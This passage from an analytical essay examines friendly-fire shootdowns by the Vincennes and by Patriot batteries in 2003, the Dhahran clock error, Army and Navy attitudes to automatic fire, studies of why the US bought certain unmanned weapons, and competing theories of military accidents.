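Defense Secretary Carlucci and Crowe announced that nobody would face discipline over the *Vincennes* shootdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist had ordered an administrative censure for one person but was told to withdraw it, according to a memorandum in another copy of the report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). Crowe argued that captains in combat had to act on uncertain information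 and needed some latitude. That is fair, but other captains could also see that the Navy had punished officers on the *Stark* for failing to fire and excused those on the *Vincennes* who fired by mistake.

There is some evidence that the *Stark* was on Rogers's mind, as Fogarty listed it among the main grounds for Rogers's decision to fire. We cannot tell whether Rogers was thinking of Brindel's reprimand or of the 37 dead sailors, but either would have pushed him toward firing. Rogers was also wary of firing, however. He had announced that he would fire at 20 miles but let the aircraft come much closer, which Fogarty took as a sign that he understood what a mistake would mean.

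TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the Navy said it had taken "appropriate accountability actions" after the *Gettysburg* shootdown. Militarnyi notes that officials avoided specifics. The investigators used harsher language than Fogarty, who had written that Rogers acted prudently, even though the *Gettysburg* mistake killed nobody and the *Vincennes* mistake killed 290 people. Rogers, however, was in the middle of a gun battle. Three cases over 37 years are too few to show a settled policy, and captains may draw different conclusions depending on which case they remember.

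### Ordinary days and interested investigators

Investigations begin with a disaster, so they cannot show how often the same habits did no harm. Nobody can calculate the error rates that the inequality requires without knowing, for example, how often officers in the Gulf correctly assumed that an Iraqi fighter would fly past, or how often a petty officer misreported an altitude when nobody was about to fire.

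According to Fogarty's report, American ships in the region challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Of these challenges, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. In one week that July, at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area that Oman's controllers handled, so crews left almost all airliners alone. Because they mostly challenged military aircraft, they may have found the F-14 report easier to believe.

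On 8 June the frigate *Halyburton* repeatedly challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as instructed and nearly hit another civilian aircraft. Dubai's controllers protested and the American embassy apologised. This was one of the month's less eventful mistakes, and it is on record because of that protest. If the pilot had ignored the warship and landed normally, there might have been nothing to investigate.

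The investigators also had ties to the command and the system they were examining. Fogarty was on Crist's staff, and a task force commander under Crist had approved the decision to fire. A representative of the Aegis programme office led the specialists who explained the tapes. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis, before leaks from the investigation put the blame on its operators. These ties are a reason for caution about the verdict that the system performed excellently, because that judgement depends on what one expects a display to do. They don't make the altitude data suspect, because the *Sides* confirmed the climb.

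The tapes corrected the Navy's first account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe initially told the public the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its airway. The speed and the dive matched the ship's report, which gave 445 knots and a descent from 7,800 ft. Six weeks later Crowe endorsed an investigation that contradicted him on all three points. Without the *Vincennes*'s recordings, the crew's sincere but mistaken account would have been much harder to challenge.

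## Investigations of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Less is public about these shootdowns than about the *Vincennes*. The Army's boards of inquiry wrote classified reports, and so did the Defense Science Board, a panel of experts that advises the Secretary of Defense. In a public summary, the Defense Science Board (2005) admitted that the data were often too sparse to establish exactly what had failed. The case is still worth studying because the Army first advised against an automatic mode, came to rely on it, and then tried to take control back during the war.

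### How automatic mode became normal

Hawley, who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, once asked an engineer at the company that built it where the logic of the automatic mode came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles that the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once an officer gave Safeguard permission to begin, the computer controlled most of the battle. That was reasonable at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when almost everything on the radar would be hostile and a single missed warhead could destroy a city. Patriot had to work at much lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. In terms of the inequality given earlier, Safeguard's logic was meant for a very high p and an enormous L, but Patriot would usually face lower values of both.

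Early studies that Hawley worked on suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, but some people in the Army still wanted to use it. When the first units received Patriot in January 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use it. The mode stayed in the software because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War emergency, so anyone who later wanted to use it had only to change a setting.

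The reason to change it came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Engineers had by then given Patriot a limited ability to hit such missiles, and crews switched to automatic mode to use it. Hawley severely criticizes what followed but accepts that a ballistic missile leaves too little time for a person to handle the engagement manually. The switch therefore fits the speed explanation well. Soldiers reported some near misses with friendly aircraft, but these had no further consequences.

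The Army left the war convinced that the new mode had worked. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the Army first claimed to have intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then within a year lowered its success rate to 79 per cent over Saudi Arabia and 40 per cent over Israel. Congress's auditors, the GAO, later put the rate at 9 per cent, and the Israeli military put it at 2 per cent. The GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) had already found that the project manager's own documents did not support a claim of 70 per cent. These figures show that the Army was much more confident than its evidence justified, but they don't show whether the computer chose its targets correctly, because a missile can miss a correctly chosen target.

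Hawley says the Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. It is unclear when the Army formally dropped the 1984 guidance, but the Defense Science Board described the 2003 operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said operators had learned to trust the software.

### The clock error at Dhahran

A failure in 1991 should have lowered that trust. On 25 February a Scud hit an Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after the Patriot battery that should have engaged it did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

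The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when it was last switched on. To predict where a Scud would be when the radar next searched for it, the computer converted this count into seconds, using a register of only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted. The clock was wrong by 0.0275 seconds after 8 hours and by 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. Because Scuds flew at about Mach 5, these small timing errors caused large errors in position. After 20 hours the radar was searching 137 m from the right place, which was enough to lose the target. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, and its radar was searching 687 m from the right place.

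Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told the crew they needed to. The Patriot project office had received Israeli data showing the drift on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned units about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials assumed nobody would run a battery for so long, since the designers had expected Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

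The Israelis had noticed the problem because they attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had recorders too, but feared that using them might shut the system down.

A person in the loop could not have saved the barracks by approving the shot, because the computer never found a target. Dhahran is therefore weak evidence about which mode to use, but better evidence that a machine's miss rate can change from day to day for reasons its crew cannot see. *Machine Failing* attributes the failure to the distance between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it.

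### The Tornado

The British board of inquiry interviewed British and American witnesses or had statements from them, and examined the wreckage and the aircraft's data recorder. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises its findings.

1. Just before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It was flying at the published speeds and heights, and had just begun to descend.
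2. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the aircraft appeared on its radar. The computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which is a missile that homes in on a radar's transmissions.
3. The battery sent an encrypted IFF query and got no reply.
4. The crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their rules of engagement let them fire at one in self-defence.
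5. They had about a minute to decide. They launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men instantly.

The Patriot system misclassified a descending jet as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were very broad. They covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and the board thought they should have covered only those Iraq was known to have.

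Ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before take-off, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But the board found no firm evidence that the equipment responded to any query during the mission. It probably lost power, a fault that did not always trigger a warning in the cockpit. The airmen had a procedure for returning without IFF but did not know they needed to use it.

The Patriot battery could also have sent a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft were using, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but they probably mattered little if the Tornado's IFF had no power, because the aircraft could not have answered either query. The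 lack of a direct link to headquarters probably mattered more, because somebody there might have recognised a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the aircraft's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, and the Army had trained them to fire early. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

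Sources disagree about how much time the crew had. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds but does not explain the figure, which may cover only the last part of the engagement. The board's figure of one minute is better documented. The difference affects what anyone could have expected of the crew. In a minute, a well-prepared crew might have called the neighbouring battery to ask about friendly aircraft, which would have been almost impossible in ten seconds.

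### Launchers on standby

Pilots were already worried about Patriots. A few days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and its pilot fired a missile at the battery, hurting no one. UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, listed avoiding American Patriots among his main concerns in his last e-mail home.

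By then Patriot commanders had tried to take back control. They left the computers in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Hawley thinks they wanted a "second look" before each shot. The computer could still track targets and prepare engagements at full speed, but making a launcher ready now also removed the only obstacle to an automatic shot.

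On 2 April White was flying back to his ship past Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the aircraft for a missile and concluded that the battery was its target. Operators at all three sites became more confident because they agreed with each other.

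The agreement between the two reports was probably weak evidence that the missile was real. According to Hawley, the "missile" was a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* adds that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could create false ballistic tracks, which it calls "ghost tracks". If that happened here, both reports came from the same fault, and the second did not independently confirm the first.

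The tactical director at the command centre then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director meant that the batteries should prepare to fire. He either did not know or did not remember that they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. The first available launcher became ready and fired. There was no missile for the interceptor to hit, but it carried its own radar seeker for the last part of its flight, and Hawley believes the seeker found White's aircraft instead.

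If this account is right, the tactical director caused the shot while trying to postpone the decision on whether to fire. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers, but the computer would not have fired without permission.

### Which mode the batteries were in

Other accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown attribute more of the decision to people. The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Center for Naval Analyses finding that the computer recommended firing and the operator agreed without independently checking the information. If so, the system was in ordinary semi-automatic operation and the operator showed severe automation bias.

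Hawley's version seems somewhat more likely. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten news report from NBC News Clone that needs some caution, quotes Central Command as saying that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and that soldiers broke the procedures for doing so. An order to change a launcher's status is closer to Hawley's account than an order to fire would be. Hawley also had access to the inquiry's documents and to people who knew the case, but the naval analyst, who briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's performance in the war, probably did too. The two may be describing the same act, if approving a change to "ready" in effect meant approving the shot.

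The Tornado case is also confusing because sources describe the battery's operating mode differently. Breaking Defense says that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while FlightGlobal (2004) reported that this one was in "autonomous mode". The British summary uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was operating without its normal connection to headquarters. It also says that the crew launched the missile and discusses what would have happened if they had delayed, which suggests that a person fired it.

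Both descriptions could be true. Hawley refers specifically to the batteries' automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and a later Army manual sets different modes for different kinds of target. A battery could therefore have been ready to fire automatically at a ballistic missile while its crew still had to authorise a shot at an anti-radiation missile. Most plausibly, people fired at the Tornado and the computer fired at the F/A-18, but the public evidence is not enough to be certain.

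This makes the Tornado shootdown a poor example of a machine acting alone, though it is often used as one. CNA (2018), formerly the Center for Naval Analyses, argues that people debating autonomous weapons put too much faith in human control of the final trigger pull. On this reading, a person had that control when the Tornado was shot down, but it did not protect the crew because the error had already been made during identification.

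### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that time. If each missile and each sortie counts as one track, the chance that a track was hostile is 9 ÷ 41,009, or about 0.02 percent.

In the illustration at the start, switching to automatic fire reduced missed attackers by 50 percentage points and increased false shots by 4 points. With the same error rates over Iraq, automatic fire is better only if

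L ÷ F > (41,000 ÷ 9) × (0.04 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 364

A missed missile would have to be about 360 times as bad as a false shot. The two shootdowns killed an average of 1.5 people each, so if only lives counted, each missed missile would have to kill about 540. The Scud at Dhahran killed 28. Commanders were worried about chemical warheads, and one landing on a crowded camp might conceivably have killed hundreds, but it would be bold to assume that every missile would do so.

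But these error rates are much too high for the real Patriot. A machine that fired on 5 per cent of friendly sorties would have attacked about 2,050 aircraft. Patriot batteries shot down two, or one in every 20,500 sorties. They were not assigned general air defence in 2003, so most aircraft could become targets only if the computer mistook them for missiles.

The result changes completely if we use the actual number of shootdowns. The table lists both as results of automatic fire, on the assumption, which favors the crews, that crews in the loop would have made no such mistakes.

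| Assumption | Extra false shots with automatic fire | Extra missiles stopped | How much worse than a false shot a miss must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates from the opening illustration | 1,640 | 4.5 | 364 times |
| Two shootdowns, and crews would have missed half the missiles | 2 | 4.5 | 0.4 times |
| Two shootdowns, and crews would have missed one missile | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| Two shootdowns, and crews would have missed none | 2 | 0 | Automatic fire never pays |

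Whether automatic fire was a good choice therefore depends on how many of the nine missiles would have got past crews who had to approve each shot, which nobody measured. The figure of 360 is still a useful warning about using a weapon designed to defend against heavy attacks in airspace full of friendly aircraft, but it is not an estimate of Patriot's performance.

Two of the 11 Patriot engagements hit friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of engagements were fratricides. This figure is much higher than one in 20,500 because it measures the same two mistakes against engagements rather than sorties. With only nine real targets, even a very rare mistake made up a large share of engagements. To reduce that share to 1 per cent, Patriot would have had to fire wrongly only about once in 450,000 sorties. *Machine Failing* gives 25 per cent because it includes the F-16 incident, but no Patriot fired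 in that case, so 18 per cent is the better figure.

An operator looking at an alert needed to know how likely that kind of alert was to be real. All nine real targets were ballistic missiles, and the anti-radiation missile alert that led to a shot was false. Crews had good reason to trust ballistic missile alerts more than anti-radiation missile alerts, but the British board found that their training concentrated on recognising generic threats, with little on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

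### Did the successes justify the risk?

Patriot's defenders have a strong case that it protected people. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. None of the attacking missiles did any damage or killed anyone in the coalition. The board's report criticised the way the system worked but called the overall result "a substantial success". Patriot units also held their fire when there was no need to shoot. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokesperson as saying that Patriot units did not engage another six missiles because of where those missiles were going to land.

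*Patriots hold your applause* (2003) reports a less favorable view from Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a research group. She pointed out that Patriot had faced no Scuds, only slower missiles that were easier to hit, and that it had failed to stop low-flying Iraqi cruise missiles. The Defense Science Board partly agreed about the slower missiles, but thought their short range and the height at which Patriot had to intercept them made them fairly demanding targets.

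Samson's objection matters for predicting how Patriot would do in a harder war, but the slowness of the incoming missiles did not make the soldiers it protected in 2003 any less safe. A more serious problem for the defence of automatic fire is that the successes show that Patriot's missiles and radars worked, but not that firing automatically was necessary. Nine incoming missiles in 30 days was far from the massed attack the automatic mode was meant for, so its supporters have to rely on the short time available against each missile.

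### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the will to fix it. Air-defence units could not share a common picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's automatic protocol, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the Army was fighting. The board wanted operators to have more control.

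In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's team at the Army Research Laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The team concluded that designers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to operators, without checking whether people could do that job. Crews then trusted the computer too much, partly because the Army had taught them to. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called the system "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

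Kahn and colleagues quote Hawley's remark that a badly trained crew makes a semi-automatic system fully automatic, and the Tornado shootdown supports it. The crew apparently had to authorise the shot, and did so because the screen showed a missile and their rules allowed it.

The remark only partly fits the F/A-18 shootdown. The tactical director's training may have been inadequate, but by Hawley's own account the director did not want to fire yet, and his order led to a shot only because the system was in automatic mode.

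Better training might not have saved the Tornado either. *Machine Failing* argues that experienced operators would still have had little time to overrule the computer, and no more information to go on. It puts more of the blame on how the Army bought the software, since users tested it properly only when it was too late to change the design. Hawley remembers an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel because it had already paid for it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not correct the fault and the Army did not tell its operators about it.

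Hawley had warned about much of this in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that it had predicted everything that went wrong. He therefore has a stake in concluding that the accidents were predictable. But he also criticized his own profession in a 2007 review of two decades of human-factors work on Patriot. The review found that specialists kept studying controls and displays while the operator's job changed from firing the weapon to supervising a computer. They often classified serious difficulties as training problems for somebody to fix later, and usually nobody did.

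The investigators disagreed about individual blame. The Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because it relied on hindsight. Central Command decided against any disciplinary action, and White's father said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

### The reforms and how long they lasted

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so the restriction did no harm but was never tested. In 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve firing.

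Some Patriot units kept putting their launchers on standby after the war, even though the practice had failed badly. The Army eventually gave them a better control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). With Weapon Safe on, an operator must explicitly approve each engagement, so readying a launcher no longer authorizes it to fire.

The Army also changed its rules on when crews may use automatic mode. According to Brookings, a later manual allows crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles only manually, to reduce fratricide. They may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic. This division is sensible if the computer identifies targets correctly, but in 2003 it labelled one friendly jet an anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile, so this rule alone would have protected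 neither. It is also unclear how routine automatic fire fits with the Air Force's authority over every shot, unless the Air Force approves the shots in advance.

Other changes addressed the identification problem directly. New software was meant to correct the faults of 2003, and the Army tried replacing the two people deciding in a van with a larger command post, similar to an Aegis ship's combat information centre. When soldiers tested these changes in 2006, Hawley reported that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The request to release the software to units nevertheless included what he called the usual assurances that all was well.

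Air defences still hit friendly aircraft. In March 2026, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026).

Training changed the least. Instructors began to cover incidents like those of 2003 and to teach operators how to question the computer's classification, which Hawley considers an important break with the belief that the system was always right. But courses did not get much longer. His team successfully demonstrated to the Army a way of teaching through repeated practice on difficult cases. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method. It also kept moving operators to other jobs before they had time to become experts.

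## Comparisons between services, weapons and accidents

An investigator of a single shootdown can usually find a dozen contributing factors but cannot easily tell which of them mattered. Comparing cases helps. If two crews had the same equipment and used it differently, the equipment cannot explain the difference. But real crews differ in several ways at once, so most of the argument is about which differences matter.

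### The Army's default and the Navy's

Kahn and colleagues compared Patriot with Aegis because the two systems offer nearly the same modes, from manual identification to automatic fire.

The Army and the Navy gave their crews different instructions. In May 2002, ten months before the invasion of Iraq, an Army manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy left more of the work to its sailors. Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's policies and training can cause automation bias in its crews.

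This would be strong evidence if the services differed only in their policies, but they also differed in other ways.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Stopping ballistic missiles | Defending ships against aircraft and missiles |
| People involved | Two deciding in a van | Several sailors identifying tracks, and the captain close by |
| Automatic mode | Mostly all or nothing | Separate rules that a captain can switch on one at a time |
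| Official attitude | Automatic by default (2002 manual) | Wary of the equipment (1991 manual) |

The official attitudes also come from different kinds of document, eleven years apart. One is an operations manual for Patriot units, and the other is a training manual for officers who manage a ship's weapons department.

The Army's default probably owes more to its mission than to its culture. The 2002 manual justified the default by pointing out how little time a crew has once the computer has classified a target as a ballistic missile. The Army has also been wary of automatic fire at aircraft but accepted it against ballistic missiles, and an attitude peculiar to the Army would not change so neatly with the target.

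The Navy also accepts automatic fire when time is short enough, as Phalanx and the Auto-Special setting show. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate Autonomy* says both systems have fully automatic modes because a salvo of missiles can be more than people can handle.

Crew size is harder to separate from culture. Two people in a van cannot divide the work of identification as a ship's crew can, so they have more reason to rely on the computer. But the Army chose that crew size. It experimented with a larger command post after 2003, and evidently could have done so earlier.

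Culture and training seem to matter most for how crews responded to recommendations. The Army taught operators to trust the computer's labels for every kind of target, which the shortage of time against ballistic missiles does not explain. The crew that shot down the Tornado apparently had to approve the shot and did so.

The Navy's approach did not prevent mistakes either. Kahn and colleagues accept this and use the *Vincennes* as their example of harm from a bias against automation. It is a poor example because it relies on the false claim that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian. A month after they published their paper, the *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly jet.

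A better test would compare crews on the same mission. Some Aegis ships also defend against ballistic missiles, so researchers could check whether their crews use automatic fire as readily as Patriot crews do. If so, the mission would be the better explanation. If the Navy still insisted on human approval, culture would look more important. Kahn and colleagues do not make this comparison, and the Navy is unlikely to publish the settings its ships use.

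The comparison of airliners draws on far more experience. Airbus generally designs its aircraft to stop a pilot from exceeding safe limits, while Boeing's aircraft warn the pilot, who can still exceed them. The two companies built nearly all the large passenger aircraft in the Western world, and both have very good safety records, so whether the machine or the pilot has the final say does not seem to determine how safe a system is.

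Both companies have also had disasters. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after Boeing added software that it had not explained well to pilots. In 2009 ice on an Air France Airbus caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which the automation normally prevented, and did not recognise the stall despite the computer's warnings. Kahn and colleagues think either philosophy can work if a company applies it consistently and crews understand it. That lesson is useful for weapons too, although airliners rarely face an enemy trying to deceive or shoot at them.

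### The same tasks in other countries

Comparing several countries is another way to judge whether mission or culture matters more. If armed forces with very different traditions automate the same tasks, the tasks are probably the reason.

The early cases broadly support this. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, describes the first autonomous weapons as mainly air defences, such as Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper, used against incoming projectiles. Paul Scharre, in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, adds the active protection systems that defend vehicles. In each case the weapon protects something nearby, the target arrives very fast, and a person can supervise the system and turn it off.

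Speed is not the only reason for automation, even among the older weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Harpy-class loitering munitions among the automatic systems that states have fielded for decades. Harpy is an Israeli offensive weapon that circles over an area and dives on enemy radars. Its users don't have to act within seconds, but its targets are comparatively easy to identify because they transmit, and there may be no radio link through which a person could approve the strike.

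The list of producers has since grown. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) reported that the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel had led the field, but that producers from China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe had become more prominent. It also found that nearly every country with a substantial arms industry was adding autonomous functions to its weapons. Stop Killer Robots campaigns for new international law on these weapons, so it has a reason to stress their spread, but its list of countries is unsurprising.

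The number of countries that own weapons with an automatic mode is a poor guide to how many have handed over decisions. The US Army had an automatic mode on Patriot in 1984 but told its units not to use it, and any list of countries with automatic air defences would still have included the United States. Countries also buy weapons from each other. If ten armies bought Patriot with the automatic mode already in its software, that would not show that each had independently decided automatic fire was wise.

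Scharre also warns against treating automatic defences as a precedent for machines that hunt targets on their own, with nobody there to switch them off. Militaries' long experience with Aegis and Phalanx gives them little evidence about how such machines would perform.

### Why America bought the unmanned weapons it did

In these comparisons, the military already owns the weapon. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald ask the earlier question of why the American services bought some unmanned weapons and neglected others. The book covers mines, torpedoes, missiles, satellites and drones. The Hoover Institution summarises the puzzle as why munitions dominated the earlier unmanned arsenal but remotely controlled aircraft dominate today's.

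New Books Network's *The Rise of Unmanned Warfare* describes a study based on interviews with senior decision-makers, military doctrine and historical records. The researchers used process tracing, which means following a decision step by step and checking whether the causes a theory predicts appear in the documents and testimony. Comparing many weapons within one country keeps the political system and the defence industry roughly constant, which makes it easier to see why some weapons did better than others.

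At the book's launch at the Hoover Institution, Schneider named service identity as the most important cause, meaning how each service sees itself and how it thinks wars should be fought, usually from a ship, aircraft or vehicle with people in it. According to the book, two beliefs also shaped the past 30 years. One was that the right technology produces sudden leaps in military power. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's small Office of Net Assessment, spread this idea by cultivating officers and scholars who later became influential. The other, which officers took from Vietnam, was that the American public would abandon a war if too many soldiers died.

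The second belief may not be true. Schneider learned it as a new Air Force officer in 2005, but later found that the research was more complicated, and that Americans tolerate losses better when they believe in a war and expect to win. This helps the book's argument, because if officers bought weapons to satisfy a public demand that did not exist, their beliefs shaped their choices independently of the facts.

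*Investing in Emerging Technologies* (Schneider, 2023) gives several examples of a service's identity shaping which weapons it accepted. The Navy resisted the torpedo, which threatened a fleet organised around large ships with big guns, and neglected it again after the First World War. In the 1970s the Air Force opposed cruise missiles because it feared for the funding of its new B-1 bomber, even though the missiles were precise and could sometimes get past air defences better than a crewed aircraft. The Navy accepted ballistic missiles only after Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the development of nuclear submarines, realised that they would give submarines a larger role.

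The best evidence for professional identity as an explanation may be a drone that the Navy wanted to fly from aircraft carriers. The original idea was for an attack aircraft, but the Navy turned it into a tanker for refuelling other aircraft. Both versions were unmanned and would have to operate from a carrier, so a general dislike of drones does not explain the change. The change fits the identity explanation because the tanker helps pilots do their job, whereas the attack drone would have done it for them. However, the tanker carries no weapons, so mistakes with it are less dangerous, which could also explain the Navy's choice.

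The Air Force is harder to explain. Fighter pilots have led it for decades, yet it bought more drones than any other service. Schneider argues that the Air Force is insecure about its independence and will accept an unpleasant technology to stop another service from getting it. Some good evidence supports this. Theodore von Kármán, a rocket scientist who advised the Air Force's first commander, admitted that they had called missiles "pilotless aircraft" to keep the project away from the Army.

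But if identity can explain both why the Air Force rejected cruise missiles and why it embraced drones, it could explain almost anything, so the theory needs a testable rule. Schneider comes close to one when she observes that services innovated when Congress made them compete for a mission, whereas joint projects nearly always lost support. Researchers should be able to check that pattern against new weapons.

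Identity also does not explain the timing. James Roche, then Secretary of the Air Force, told Schneider that there had been a lot of resistance to arming the Predator drone until "two buildings fell over" on 11 September 2001. The Air Force's identity can't have changed much that autumn. The authors accept that war often overrides identity, and Schneider adds that General Atomics, which had developed the Predator largely without a request from the Pentagon, would probably have failed without the war.

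Reviewers generally admired the research but disagreed with parts of the explanation. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a review for the Australian Army's research centre, Rhodes wanted more on what commanders needed. The Predator could watch a place for longer than crewed aircraft could, and perhaps the Air Force bought so many because they were useful. This is a serious alternative, because a service may buy the same aircraft whether it is choosing what works or what suits its beliefs.

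A 2026 review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, objects that the book hardly mentions the CIA, which pioneered the Predator's use. The objection is a good one, even if a CIA journal might be expected to make it. The CIA is not built around pilots, so comparing its treatment of the same drone with the Air Force's would have been an unusually direct test of whether an organization's identity matters.

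A review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* in Strategic Studies Quarterly found the causal process "somewhat ambiguous" and asked whether influential people had shaped the arsenal or had only responded to events. The reviewer also thought the book treated beliefs as the main cause, whereas Schneider put service identity first. The evidence probably does not settle which cause mattered more, since a careful reader and an author ranked them differently.

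The book is also of limited use on the question of delegation. Although a Predator has no one aboard, its crew on the ground chooses when to fire, so pilots' feelings about drones are better evidence about professional identity than about trust in a computer's judgement.

Underwater weapons are an exception. Radio control works badly under the sea, so an underwater drone would have to make many decisions alone. Schneider thinks this is one reason the Navy has been reluctant to invest in such drones. Poor communications seem to have deterred the Navy from buying them, rather than encouraging it to delegate decisions to them.

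### Three theories of why accidents happen

*Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, tests three theories of failure by comparing the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns, a collision at sea and a successful airlift.

According to normal accidents theory, some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect each other in ways nobody can fully foresee, and tightly coupled, so one failure sets off another before anyone can intervene. These two features require opposite kinds of management. When failures spread quickly, somebody at the top needs the authority to act at once, but in a complex system the people close to the equipment may be the only ones who understand what is happening.

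The high-reliability theory came from studies of organisations that did dangerous work with few accidents, including the Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers. Its supporters think these organisations had few accidents because their people defer to whoever knows most, learn from small failures, and move authority up or down the hierarchy as the situation requires.

Ding proposes a third theory, that many accidents begin when a military buys its software. Contractors have usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which they fix the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system. Operators get to try it only near the end, when major changes are too expensive, so even known faults may stay in. The display may be confusing, or the designers may have misunderstood how operators would use the system. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70 to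 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage.

| Theory | Where the accident begins | What investigators should find |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | In the structure of the system | An unforeseen combination of events |
| High reliability | In the organisation using it | Poor training, tired crews or neglected expertise |
| Software development | In the contract and design, often years earlier | A foreseeable fault that operators had no chance to get fixed |

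#### The McCain collision

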